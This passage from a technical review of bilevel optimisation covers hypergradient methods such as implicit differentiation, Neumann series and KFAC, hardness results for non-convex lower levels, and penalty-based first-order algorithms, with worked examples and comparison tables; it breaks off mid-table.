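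*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces REPLAY, which saves only a few training states and reruns training from the nearest one whenever the backward pass needs a state in between. This works only if training is deterministic, so the method fixes the order of the data and every other source of randomness. A run of T steps needs on the order of k·log_k(T) saved states and 1 + log_k(T) training runs, where the user picks k. With T = 1,024 and k = 32, that is about 64 saved states instead of 1,024, but it takes three training runs instead of one, plus the backward pass.

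The gradient that REPLAY computes is exact but not always usable. Engstrom and colleagues found that it often had infinite values under ordinary training, so they first had to modify their networks, for instance by moving normalisation layers and scaling down the output.

Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, reduce the other part of the memory, which holds the intermediate results within each step. Because the Hessian is symmetric, they can compute its products by forward differentiation of the gradient, which avoids storing the gradient's intermediate results. On language models of 57 to 306 million parameters with two to eight unrolled steps, this saved about 75% of that memory in most configurations. The median time saving was 12%.

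If the leader has only a few variables, such as one penalty weight, we can update dy/dx at each step of the follower's optimisation without storing earlier steps. But dy/dx has one column for each leader variable, so this becomes impractical when the leader is a network.

### Solving for the response directly

Implicit differentiation first trains the follower, then solves G_yy v = F_y with a few Hessian-vector products. Its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the follower's training. Its error comes from stopping the follower's training and the linear solve before they converge.

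Conjugate gradient is the standard solver. Each iteration computes one Hessian-vector product, moves v the best distance along a search direction, and picks a next direction that doesn't undo the progress so far. In exact arithmetic it finishes in at most as many iterations as there are parameters. The number of iterations needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature. It can fail if G curves downwards in some direction, and noise from small batches also disrupts it.

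The Neumann series is simpler. It replaces the inverse by

α[I + (I − αG_yy) + (I − αG_yy)² + …]

and stops after J terms. The step size α must be small enough for the terms to shrink. Many descriptions use α = 1, and in the running example, where G_yy = 2, the sum would then alternate between 1 and 0 and never settle at ½. If the follower has already converged, J terms with α = η give exactly the same answer as backpropagating through its last J gradient steps, but without saved states.

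The cheapest option that still counts the response replaces the Hessian by the identity matrix, so that v = F_y. The table shows where the running example ends up if the follower always responds fully but the leader uses an approximate inverse, with α = 0.1 for the series:

| Approximation | Value used for 1/G_yy | x | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response term (alternating updates) | 0 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
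| Neumann, 1 term | 0.10 | 0.86 | 2.06 | 0.73 |
| Neumann, 3 terms | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.89 | 0.45 |
| Neumann, 10 terms | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Exact | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 0.16 |
| Identity | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

A short series underestimates the follower's response, so the leader stops too close to the Nash point. In this example, the identity overestimates the response, and the leader overshoots to x = 0. Multiplying the identity by ½ would fix this because the example has only one curvature to match. With many follower parameters, no single constant is right for all of them.

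A short series is least accurate in flat directions. Ten terms recover 89% of the inverse when the curvature is 2. If the follower had a second parameter with curvature 0.02, ten terms would recover only 2% of that parameter's inverse, and reaching 89% would take about 1,100 terms. The follower also moves furthest in flat directions for a given push, so a short series underestimates some of the largest responses.

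Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, measured these errors on linear regression with 100 random examples, where the true inverse is easy to compute. They also tested KFAC, which treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature matrix by the Kronecker product of two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, KFAC stores 2 million numbers instead of the 10¹² in the full matrix.

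| Approximation | Relative error, 10 parameters | Relative error, 500 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 17% | 49% |
| Neumann, 3 terms | 11% | 80% |
| Neumann, 50 terms | 0.01% | 14% |
| Conjugate gradient, 3 iterations | 0.11% | 30% |
| Conjugate gradient, 10 iterations | 0.06% | 7.8% |
| KFAC | 0.76% | 0.76% |

With 500 parameters and 100 examples, the loss is flat in most directions, apart from a tiny constant that Liao and colleagues add to the Hessian to make it invertible. In this setting, approximating the inverse Hessian with three Neumann terms works worse than replacing it with the identity. The KFAC row overstates how well KFAC would work in a deep network, because for this kind of model KFAC matches the Hessian exactly except for sampling noise, whereas in a deep network it also ignores interactions between layers.

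Their experiments on real networks are better evidence. On a ResNet-18 that had to learn which training labels were wrong, KFAC took 0.69 seconds per iteration, or 0.26 seconds if they recomputed the curvature only every tenth step, which raised the best test loss from 1.24 to 1.35. On BERT, KFAC was the most accurate method at every size of follower they tried. They also ran a test where the leader alters images so that a classifier can't learn from them:

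| Method | Time | ResNet-18 accuracy afterwards (lower is better for the leader) |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | 11.5 hours | 78.2% |
| KFAC | 3.8 hours | 42.3% |
| Error minimisation (not bilevel) | under 0.5 hours | 32.7% |

KFAC outperformed conjugate gradient in a third of the time, but a method that does not solve a bilevel problem was faster and more effective than either.

### What one leader step costs

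These costs exclude training the follower and computing the gradient of F. A "product" is a Hessian-vector product, and a "vector" has one number per follower parameter.

| Method | Time | Memory | Source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling all K steps | K products | K saved states | assumes the follower stops after K steps |
| Truncation to the last J steps | J products | J saved states | ignores the effect of x on earlier steps |
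| Conjugate gradient, J iterations | J products, plus G_xy v | about 4 vectors | unfinished solve |
| Neumann series, J terms | up to J products, plus G_xy v | about 2 vectors | understates the response in flat directions |
| Identity | G_xy v | 1 vector | treats all directions as equally curved |

Suppose the follower takes ten gradient steps and the leader then runs ten iterations of conjugate gradient. If each matrix-vector product takes as much compute as two to four gradients, one leader step takes as much as about 33 to 55 gradients. Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity, and estimating G_xy v from two ordinary gradients, reduces this to about 13. With the same compute, weighted-sum training could take 33 to 55 steps in the first case and 13 in the second.

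Single-loop methods need even less computation. They warm-start both the follower and v, and improve each by one step per leader step, as BADR does for its fairness weights. One backward pass through G_y·v gives both G_yy v and G_xy v, so a leader step takes about as much computation as four to six gradients. However, y and v always lag behind x, and the follower's parameters, v and any optimiser state all have to fit in memory. *BROS* (2026) reduces that memory by working in randomly chosen subspaces. Dong and colleagues use the fact that training the follower and solving for v involve the same Hessian. Their version of an existing method needs one Hessian-vector product per iteration of the solve for v, instead of two.

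### How large the runs have become

In 2020, Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud used a truncated Neumann series to tune millions of hyperparameters for networks with millions of weights. Before that, people had mostly tuned a handful of hyperparameters at a time. Researchers have since applied bilevel optimisation to language models with billions of parameters, usually by making the follower small.

The common way to save memory is LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on to each of its large weight matrices. A rank-8 add-on to a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix has 48,000 numbers, compared with 9 million in the matrix itself. *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) reports choosing training data for Llama-3.2-3B with rank-8 LoRA on two H200 GPUs. Engstrom and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B with rank-128 LoRA while optimising 270,679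 leader variables, one per training example. The selected data raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 41.2% to 42.5%. LoRA shrinks the saved states and the vectors in conjugate gradient by a factor of a hundred or more, but every product still has to pass through the whole frozen model.

Runs that train every weight are smaller. Liao and colleagues trained all of BERT, which has over 100 million parameters. Dong and colleagues' largest test was on GPT-2. Kemaev and colleagues compared memory use for models of up to 16 billion parameters, but for models of one billion or more, the standard method would have needed more than ten times the memory of any available device. *GUILD* (2026) uses REPLAY to estimate how each demonstration affects a policy that learns by imitation.

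### What sharing or splitting the parameters changes

If both levels share all the parameters, there is no separate follower and no hypergradient, and a step of dynamic barrier descent requires computing only about two gradients.

When the leader and the follower train different layers, the Hessian covers only the follower's layers. Liao and colleagues had the follower train the last layer of BERT, about 6% of the parameters, then the last seven layers, then all twelve. Conjugate gradient and the Neumann series became impractical as the follower trained more layers, because they ran short of memory or lost accuracy. Training only the last layer sometimes gave higher accuracy than training all twelve.

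An accurate hypergradient is practical to compute when the follower is small. A fairness layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, so its Hessian takes 400 megabytes and a modern chip can factorise it in under a second. Building the matrix takes 10,000 Hessian-vector products, so a few dozen iterations of conjugate gradient would still take less compute. Either way, a developer could feasibly compute the response term that FairBiNN's printed loop leaves out. They would first need to add a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal, because many settings of the fairness layers close the gap equally well.

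When the leader chooses weights for the training examples, F usually depends on x only through the trained model, so F_x = 0 and the response term is the whole hypergradient. Alternating updates ignore that term, so they would never change the weights. The last multiplication, by G_xy, takes little compute. If the lower-level loss is the sum of x_iℓ_i, where ℓ_i is the loss on example i, then entry i of G_xy v is ∇ℓ_i·v, and one backward pass gives all the entries. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) uses a single look-ahead step and a finite-difference estimate of the product. The single step replaces the Hessian with the identity, so the leader raises the weight of every example whose gradient has a positive inner product with the gradient of F.

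## What breaks when the lower level is a deep network?

The hypergradient formula assumes that the follower has exactly one best response and that the Hessian G_yy has an inverse. When the follower is a deep network, both assumptions usually fail. The smallest deep network has one weight in each of two layers, so it multiplies its input by y₁y₂. If the follower trains it on one example with input 1 and target x, its loss is

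G = (y₁y₂ − x)²

When x = 1, every pair of weights with a product of 1 has zero loss, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1). The loss G is not convex, since it is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at (0, 0), the point halfway between them. The gradient is zero at (0, 0), so gradient descent that starts there never moves.

At (1, 1), all four entries of the Hessian are 2, so it has no inverse. Differentiating the follower's optimality condition gives only dy₁/dx + dy₂/dx = 1. If the target rises by 0.1, the sum of the two weights must also rise by 0.1, but the increase can be split between them in any proportion. If F = (y₁ − 2)², the hypergradient is −2 when only the first weight changes and 0 when only the second does. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) uses the smallest response that satisfies the equation, which splits the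 change equally and gives −1. This is a convention, because the bilevel problem doesn't determine the split.

Such ties are the norm in practice. Vicol and colleagues list seven common bilevel tasks, including hyperparameter tuning, architecture search and example weighting, and in all seven the follower usually has many equally good solutions. Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026) add in *Select-then-differentiate* that the minimisers often form connected sets. Two minimisers can have nearly the same training loss but very different validation losses, and in many applications the validation loss is the upper-level objective F.

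### A leader's objective that jumps

Let the follower choose y between −1 and 1 to minimise G = xy, and let the leader's objective be F = x² + y. When x is negative, the follower picks y = 1, so F = x² + 1. When x is positive, it picks y = −1, so F = x² − 1. As x crosses zero from the left, F drops from about 1 to about −1.

At x = 0 every y is equally good for the follower. The optimistic value there is −1, and x = 0 solves the optimistic problem. The pessimistic value is 1, and the pessimistic problem has no solution, for the same reason as in the earlier example with −xy.

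The slope of the leader's objective F is 2x on both sides of zero, so gradient descent gets no information about the drop. Starting from x = −1 with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.8. As x approaches zero from the left, F approaches 1 and the gradient vanishes. This looks like ordinary convergence, although F is lower by 2 just across zero.

*On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Zhang, 2023) proves that the leader's objective is continuous for every continuous F only if the follower's set of best responses changes continuously with x. When the follower is non-convex, that condition isn't enough in practice, as an example from *A Correspondence-Driven Approach for Bilevel Decision-making with Nonconvex Lower-Level Problems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows. The follower's loss G = (y − x)⁴ − 2(y − x)² has two equally good minima, at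 y = x − 1 and y = x + 1, which move smoothly with x. But gradient descent from y = 0 ends at x + 1 when x is slightly negative and at x − 1 when x is slightly positive. With F = x² + y, the leader's objective therefore drops by 2 as x increases through zero.

If G is convex in y, a small penalty on the size of y gives the follower a single best response again. Adding 0.05y² to xy makes the follower choose y = −10x for x between −0.1 and 0.1, so y now changes continuously from 1 to −1. The solution moves from x = 0 to x = 0.1, where F = −0.99. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (Solla and Royset, 2026) combines such a penalty with a second kind of smoothing, and proves that under local conditions the method approaches stationary points of the original problem. A small penalty doesn't help with the two-minimum loss, because both minima remain.

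For non-convex followers, Jiang and colleagues average the leader's objective over random Gaussian shifts of x. In the xy example, shifts with a standard deviation of 0.05 give the averaged objective a slope of about −16 at zero, so gradient descent crosses the drop. The solution moves to x ≈ 0.14, where the true F is −0.98. Estimating the gradient of the averaged objective requires training the follower separately for each of many sampled values of x.

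### How hard the problem can get

Jeroslow proved in 1985 that even linear bilevel problems are NP-hard, and Ben-Ayed and Blair (1988), in *Computational Difficulties of Bilevel Linear Programming*, gave a simpler proof based on the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. The knapsack problem is to choose some of the whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ so that their sum is as large as possible without exceeding a limit B. In the bilevel version, the leader picks each x_i between 0 and 1, with Σa_i x_i ≤ B. The follower makes each y_i as large as possible subject to y_i ≤ x_i and y_i ≤ 1 − x_i, so y_i equals the distance from x_i to the nearest whole number. The leader minimises −Σa_i x_i + MΣy_i. If M is large enough, every x_i is 0 or 1 at the optimum, so the leader has to solve the knapsack problem.

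Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, prove that the problem stays NP-complete even with a single leader variable and every variable between 0 and 1. In their construction, the follower's response contains the base-3 digits of the leader's variable x, so one number encodes a list of yes-or-no choices. The problem becomes tractable if the number of follower variables or follower constraints is fixed. With one leader variable, a local optimum is fast to find, so the difficulty lies in finding the global one.

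*Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* (Bolte, Lê and colleagues, 2025) shows that the leader's objective in an infinitely smooth bilevel problem can be almost any function that takes the lower value wherever it jumps. Even if the follower's problem is convex, the leader's objective can have any number of jumps. In a variant of one of the paper's building blocks, the follower chooses y to minimise G = (1 − xy)², and the leader chooses x to minimise F = xy − 1. For any x other than 0, the follower picks y = 1/x, which gives F = 0. At x = 0, the follower can't affect G, and F = −1. As a function of x, the leader's objective is therefore flat except at its minimum, so gradients don't help locate it.

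They also prove that with polynomials of degree at most five, deciding whether the leader can get below a given value is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, one level above NP. In the proof, the leader picks a whole number from a range, and the follower looks for a subset of given numbers that adds up to it. The leader succeeds only if no such subset exists. Checking a proposed answer therefore means ruling out every response of the follower, whereas a correct answer to an NP problem comes with a proof that is quick to check.

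Chen, Xu and Zhang ask for less than the global optimum, only a point where the hypergradient is small, and still get a negative result. Their follower's loss is a convex quadratic in q variables:

G = ⅛(y₁ − 1/√q)² + ⅛Σ(y_{j+1} − y_j)²

The follower's objective has a single minimiser, where every y_j equals 1/√q. F depends only on the second half of the y variables and is flat when they are all zero. Starting from zero, each gradient step can make at most one more variable in the chain nonzero. For a method that takes T leader steps with K follower steps each, the construction uses q = 2TK, so training ends before any variable in the second half changes. The leader therefore stays at x = 0, where its true objective, (x + 1)²/2, is 0.5, while the solution is x = −1.

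With T = 100 and K = 10, the chain has 2,000 variables. The follower's loss at the start is 6 × 10⁻⁵, so the follower looks almost converged, but the start is at distance 1 from the minimiser. G is strongly convex here, but its curvature in the flattest direction is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The result therefore rules out a useful guarantee that assumes strong convexity but no lower bound on the curvature.

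None of this proves that bilevel training of a real network must fail. The linear and polynomial proofs encode a logic or number puzzle in the follower's constraints or loss, and they concern exact answers. Fitting even a three-neuron network exactly is NP-hard in the worst case, yet people train far larger ones every day. The chain passes information along one variable per step, whereas a single backward pass through a network usually reaches every layer. A network's size doesn't rule out such a chain, though, since a billion parameters are more than enough for one of length 2,000. The hardness results do show that smoothness or convexity alone can't support a general guarantee, so any guarantee must assume more about the network's loss.

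### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

The usual extra assumption, apart from strong convexity, is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. Let g(x) be the lowest value of G that the follower can reach for a given x. The condition holds if, for some μ > 0 and every x and y,

‖G_y(x, y)‖² ≥ 2μ(G(x, y) − g(x))

The condition requires the follower's loss to be steeper the further it is above its minimum. This excludes poor local minima, saddle points and plateaus, but allows many equally good minimisers. Every strongly convex loss satisfies the condition.

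For the two-weight network with x = 1, ‖G_y‖² = 4(y₁² + y₂²)G, so the PL condition holds with μ = 2 wherever y₁² + y₂² is at least 1, a region that includes every minimiser. It fails near (0, 0). Larger networks may satisfy the condition locally for a similar reason. Suppose the follower minimises the squared error on n examples, G = ½‖r‖², where r is the vector of errors. The gradient is Jᵀr, where J is the Jacobian of r, with one row per example and one column per parameter. If the smallest singular value of J is σ, then ‖Jᵀr‖² ≥ σ²‖r‖² = 2σ²G, which is the PL condition with μ = σ² when the network can fit the data exactly. σ can be positive when the network has at least as many parameters as examples. Liu, Zhu and Belkin showed that in very wide networks it stays positive in a region around the starting point.

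The condition is easier to meet for a fairness layer whose loss is the squared gap between two groups' average outputs. There is only one error to remove, so the condition holds as long as some change to the layer's weights can still move the gap at a reasonable rate. Classifiers and language models are harder because their usual loss may have no minimum. For example, with loss ln(1 + e^(−y)), the squared gradient shrinks like e^(−2y) as y grows, while the loss shrinks only like e^(−y), so no positive μ keeps the squared gradient at least μ times the loss for every y.

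Under the PL condition, a small follower gradient guarantees that a minimiser is nearby. *Set Smoothness Unlocks Clarke Hyper-stationarity in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Li and So, 2025) uses this to bound how far the set of best responses can move when x changes, which rules out jumps. The xy example violates the condition near x = 0, where the slope of G is x but G can be up to 2|x| above its minimum. The condition would require x² ≥ 4μ|x|, which fails for 0 < |x| < 4μ.

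The leader's objective can still have kinks. In an example from Chen, Xu and Zhang, F = xy₁ and G = ½y₂², with both follower variables between 0 and 1. G doesn't depend on y₁, so the optimistic value is min(x, 0), which has a kink at x = 0. They rule out such kinks by assuming that σF + G also satisfies the PL condition for every small σ ≥ 0. Gradient methods then reach a hypergradient of size ε in about ε⁻² gradient computations, the same as ordinary training up to a logarithmic factor, or about ε⁻⁶ with mini-batch noise in both losses. These bounds also grow as κ⁴ and κ¹² respectively, where κ is the ratio of the problem's smoothness constant to μ, so a tenfold drop in μ multiplies the noisy bound by about a trillion.

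Chen, Li and So accept the kinks and prove that, in the optimistic problem, the kinks only point upwards, like the peak of −|x|. A method that uses only function values can then find approximately stationary points. But they assume that the follower's minimisers form a convex set, and the curve y₁y₂ = 1 is not convex.

Masiha and colleagues allow the set of minimisers to be curved. They show that the hypergradient exists if exactly one of the tied minimisers is best for F, and that it should be computed at that minimiser. In the two-weight network with F = (y₁ − 2)², the best minimiser for x = 1 is (2, 0.5). F_y is zero there, so the hypergradient is 0 however the response is divided between the weights. In general, F has zero slope along the set of minimisers at the best one, so the undetermined part of the response does not affect the hypergradient.

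Besides the local PL condition, their theory requires every stationary point that is not a minimiser to be a strict local maximum. The two-weight network violates this requirement because (0, 0) is a saddle point. To find the best minimiser, their method samples N candidates and keeps the one with the lowest F. The bound on its squared error includes a term that shrinks like N^(−1/k), where k is the dimension of the set of minimisers. If k is 100, halving that term takes about 10³⁰ times as many samples. For large language models, they use a variant that needs less computation.

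Jiang and colleagues also doubt that one μ can hold for every x. Suppose the follower's loss G is y⁴ − 2y² at x = 0, which has two minima, and y² at x = 1, which has one. At least one minimum must disappear in between, and its curvature falls to zero as it does. If G changes linearly from the first loss to the second, the curvature at the two minima is 4(2 − 3x), which reaches zero at x = 2/3. With a step size of 0.1, cutting the follower's error tenfold takes about 28 steps at x = 0.6 and about 290 at x = 0.66. Jiang and colleagues prove that a small random tilt of G makes every stationary point well behaved for almost every x. But the leader can still get arbitrarily close to an exception, and the number of steps the follower will need there can't be known in advance.

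### The training procedure chooses the answer

Stopping the follower early changes the solution even when its best response is unique. In the running example, suppose the follower starts from the same y for every x, takes a fixed number of steps of size 0.1, and the leader optimises x exactly for the y that results:

| Follower starts at | Steps | x | y | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | 1 | 0.89 | −0.09 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
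| y = 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 2.35 |
| y = 0 | 10 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 1.74 | 0.21 |
| y = 1 | 10 | 0.50 | −0.12 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| anywhere | unlimited | 0.40 | −0.20 | 1.80 | 0.16 |

When the lower-level problem has a single minimiser, more steps remove the influence of the follower's starting point. When several minimisers tie, they don't, and it also matters whether the follower restarts each time x changes. With a warm start, the follower continues from its current weights, whereas with what Vicol and colleagues call a cold start, it trains from the same initial weights after every leader step. Warm starts need much less compute, so most large experiments use them.

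Suppose the leader chooses which of two examples the follower trains on. The target is y₁ = 1 for example A and y₂ = 1 for example B, and F = (y₁ − 1)² + (y₂ − 1)². From a cold start at (0, 0), training on A gives (1, 0) and training on B gives (0, 1), so F is 1 either way. With a warm start, the leader can choose A first and then B, which moves the follower to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), where F is 0. The final choice is B, but retraining from scratch on B gives F = 1, because the warm-started follower also kept what it learned from A, which is no longer in its training set.

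Vicol and colleagues found this effect in dataset distillation, where the leader designs a tiny synthetic training set. With a warm start, a model can learn far more from the path of the synthetic points over time than from the final points. *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (2023), which studies a fixed number of inner steps without warm starts, describes their finding as overfitting and information leakage. The leak does no harm if the developer wants only the trained network and checks it on fresh data, but it matters if the product is x itself, such as a set of example weights that other people will train on.

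Vicol and colleagues also question whether the optimistic solution is the right target in hyperparameter tuning. That solution is the network that does best on the validation data among all those that fit the training data equally well, so choosing it amounts to training on the validation data.

Jiang and colleagues define the follower as a given optimisation method with a given start and step sizes, and the leader's objective as F at the point this method reaches. This gives the problem a definite answer that a developer can compute, but the answer is specific to one training recipe, so changing the step size can alter it.

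### Changes that should not matter

In a bilevel problem, unlike in ordinary minimisation, adding a constraint that the solution already satisfies can make another point better than that solution. Let the follower minimise xy with y between −1 and 1, and let the leader choose x between −1 and 1 to minimise F = x + y. The optimistic solution is x = 0 and y = −1, with F = −1. Now suppose the follower must also keep y ≤ −0.5, which this solution strictly satisfies. At x = −1, the follower previously chose y = 1, giving F = 0. The new constraint rules out that response, so the follower chooses y = −0.5, giving F = −1.5, which is better for the leader than the old solution.

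Macal and Hurter discovered this effect in 1997. Dempe and Lohse, in *Dependence of Bilevel Programming on Irrelevant Data*, show that the old solution may not even remain a local optimum. It does if, for every small change in x, the follower still has a best response close to the old one. The bound that Chen, Li and So derive from the PL condition guarantees this, but not global optimality. A cap on the size of a network's weights is a constraint of this kind, and it can change the bilevel solution even if no weight reaches the cap at that solution.

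Dempe and Lohse also add variables to the follower's problem. In their example, the leader's best value is −6 when the follower controls two variables, and adding a third allows −11.75. (They print the follower's problem as a minimisation, but the numbers are right only if the follower maximises.) The old solution, with the new variable at zero, remains a strict local optimum, so a method that searches nearby would not find the better one. This is less surprising than the result for constraints, because new variables can improve an ordinary minimum too. Freezing most of a network to make the follower smaller also removes variables, so the x that is best for the small follower may not be best once all the layers train.

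## Can a bilevel problem be solved by adding a penalty?

It can, approximately, and without second derivatives. The method turns the lower level into an inequality. With g(x) as the value function, y is a best response exactly when

G(x, y) − g(x) ≤ 0

The left side, the gap, is never negative, so the constraint forces it to zero. A penalty method drops the constraint and adds the gap to the upper-level loss with a weight γ:

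minimise F(x, y) + γ(G(x, y) − g(x)) over x and y

The gap looks hard to differentiate, because g(x) depends on the best response. Call that response z, so that g(x) = G(x, z). When x changes, g changes directly, by G_x(x, z), and indirectly, because z moves. But G_y = 0 at z, so the indirect part vanishes and the gradient of g is just G_x(x, z), a result known as Danskin's theorem. The price is a second copy of the follower's parameters. One copy, z, trains on G alone, and the other, y, trains on F + γG:

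1. Move z against G_y(x, z).
2. Move y against F_y(x, y) + γG_y(x, y).
3. Move x against F_x(x, y) + γ(G_x(x, y) − G_x(x, z)).

If a step updates x and y together, it takes two backward passes, one through F + γG at (x, y) and one through G at (x, z). Grazzi and colleagues call the reformulation an important alternative to hypergradients, partly because it still makes sense when the follower has several best responses.

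In the running example g(x) = x², so the gap is (y + x/2)² and the penalised loss is F + γ(y + x/2)². Its minimiser approaches the bilevel solution as γ grows:

| γ | x | y | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.444 | −0.111 | 1.54 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.405 | −0.190 | 1.77 | 0.16 |
| limit | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.80 | 0.16 |

Using two copies, y and z, avoids computing the Hessian. Because F also affects y, y ends up about G_yy⁻¹F_y/γ away from z, and multiplying the difference in G_x between the two copies by γ gives the response term of the hypergradient. At x = 1 the exact hypergradient is 1.5, and the two-copy estimate is 1.36 with γ = 10 and 1.485 with γ = 100.

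### Still a weighted sum

The penalised loss, F + γG − γg(x), is the weighted sum with λ = γ, minus γ times the value function g(x).

When the parameters are split, that term changes the answer. The weighted sum F + 10G penalises x for the x² in G, which the follower can't remove, and ends at about (0.05, 0.07), where F = 1.77 and G = 0.01. The penalised loss subtracts this 10x², so x stays large. Its solution has F = 1.54 and G = 0.21, while the weighted sum with λ = 2 gives lower values of both, F = 1.17 and G = 0.18. The gradients of F and G don't point in opposite directions at the penalised solution for any positive γ, so the whole path to the bilevel solution lies off the Pareto front.

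When both levels share all their parameters, the value function is a constant, g*, so subtracting it has no effect on training. The penalty method is then weighted-sum training with a large λ.

### Three algorithms

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy*, apply dynamic barrier descent to the gap. At every step they restart z from the current y, take ten gradient steps on G, and compute the weight on the gap from the current gradients. At the penalised solution for a weight γ, ∇F equals −γ times the gradient of the gap, and with their default settings the new weight is γ + 0.5. The method therefore keeps moving towards the solution for a slightly larger weight. Their main theorem assumes a unique best response, the PL condition, and bounds on F, G and their gradients. The running example satisfies these bounds on a bounded region but not on the whole plane.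 For followers with several local minima, they replace the best response with the point that gradient descent reaches from the current y.

*A Fully First-Order Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (Kwon, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) introduces F²SA, which uses the three updates listed above and raises γ on a fixed schedule. It can take a single step on each variable per round. The theory requires G to be strongly convex in y, but it was the first to cover mini-batch noise for a method that uses only gradients.

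*On Penalty-based Bilevel Gradient Descent Method* (Shen, Xiao and Chen, 2023) introduces V-PBGD, which keeps the penalty weight γ fixed, trains z in an inner loop, and updates x and y together. The method requires the PL condition instead of strong convexity, plus a limit on how fast F changes with y. The paper proves that local solutions of the penalised problem are local solutions of a relaxed bilevel problem, in which the gap may be slightly above zero.

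They also show that the choice of penalty matters. Penalising ‖G_y‖², as OFMU does, can leave descent stuck at a point that isn't a best response, even though G_y is zero at every best response. Their example has only the variable y, with F = sin²(y − 2π/3) and G = y² + 2sin²y. The only minimum of G is at y = 0, but its curvature is zero at y = 2π/3, and ‖G_y‖² has a local minimum there. F is also lowest at that point, so descent can get stuck there for every γ, although G is 5.9 and its slope isn't zero. The gap penalty avoids this because its slope at 2π/3 is about 2.5γ, which moves y back towards 0.

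The gradient penalty is safer when G is convex in y. For that case, *A Tale of Two Problems* (Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses G_y = 0 as the constraint in problems with several upper-level losses. It applies its penalty method to weighting training data for reward models and for language-model alignment.

### How large should γ be?

If γ is too small, the solution is wrong. In the running example the gap is 0.012 for γ = 10 and 0.00014 for γ = 100, so a tenfold increase in γ shrinks it about a hundredfold. Shen, Xiao and Chen prove that a gap of δ needs γ on the order of 1/√δ. They show that no smaller order is enough in general with the example F = y and G = y², where the penalised solution is y = −1/(2γ) and the gap is 1/(4γ²). How fast γ must grow depends on how sharply the penalty rises. Chen and colleagues, who penalise distance from the Pareto set, find that a constant γ is enough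 if the penalty rises in proportion to distance.

If γ is too large, training becomes slow. In the running example, the penalised loss has curvature 2 in one direction and 2 + 2.5γ in another. For γ = 100 the ratio is 126, and gradient descent on x and y together diverges unless the step size is below about 0.008. Letting y converge before each update of x removes this problem, because the resulting function of x alone has curvature between 2 and 2.5 for every γ, but it shifts the extra computation to the inner loop.

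A large γ also magnifies errors. At x = 1 with γ = 100, the two copies differ by only 0.015, and an error of 0.01 in z changes the leader's gradient by 1, when its true value is 1.5. Mini-batch noise is magnified too. Keeping the hypergradient error to ε requires γ of about 1/ε, which multiplies the variance of the noise by about ε⁻². Ordinary noisy training takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ gradients to reach a gradient of length ε, so the bilevel problem should take about ε⁻⁶ gradients.

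Gu, Wu and Yang (2026) prove in *An Ω(κ_y⁸ε⁻⁶) Lower Bound for Stochastic NC-SC Bilevel Optimization with First-order Oracles* that no algorithm that sees only noisy gradients can improve on that estimate in general, even when G is strongly convex in y. Methods that also use Hessian-vector products can reach ε⁻⁴.

A month later, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Loop, Constant-Batch First-Order Penalty Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, reached a rate of ε⁻⁶ with one step per variable and a fixed batch size. Earlier methods with that rate needed inner loops or batches that grow with the required accuracy. The new algorithm, SICO, keeps z within a distance of order 1/γ from y and averages the leader's gradient over recent steps.

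SICO also reaches ε⁻⁴ under the extra assumption that the gradient on a single random example changes only a little between nearby parameter settings. SICO evaluates G_x at y and at z on the same examples, so most of the noise cancels in the difference before γ multiplies it.

*Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization …* (2026) does not assume strong convexity, and it reduces the complexity for constrained convex lower-level problems from about ε⁻⁷ to ε⁻⁴.

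The table gives complexity up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the length of the remaining gradient. Several papers define ε as the squared length, so the exponents they report are half those shown here. The papers also measure stationarity differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Assumption on G in y | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOME (2022) | PL, one minimiser | ε⁻⁸ | – |
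| F²SA (2023) | strongly convex | ε⁻³ | ε⁻⁷ |
| V-PBGD (2023) | PL | ε⁻³ | – |
| Minimax and constrained followers (2026) | no strong convexity | ε⁻⁴ | ε⁻⁹ |
| SICO (2026) | strongly convex | – | ε⁻⁶, or ε⁻⁴ with the extra assumption |

SICO's ε⁻⁶ bound also grows as the eleventh power of the follower's condition number, and the lower bound of Gu and colleagues grows as the eighth.

### Leaving out the second copy

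For a language model, a second copy of the follower can be the difference between fitting in memory and not. There are two ways to avoid it, and they lead to different places. One omits only the value function, which leaves the plain weighted sum. The other omits both G terms from the leader's update, so that x follows F_x alone. For the running example with γ = 10:

| Leader's update | x | y | F | G |
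|---|---|---|---|---|
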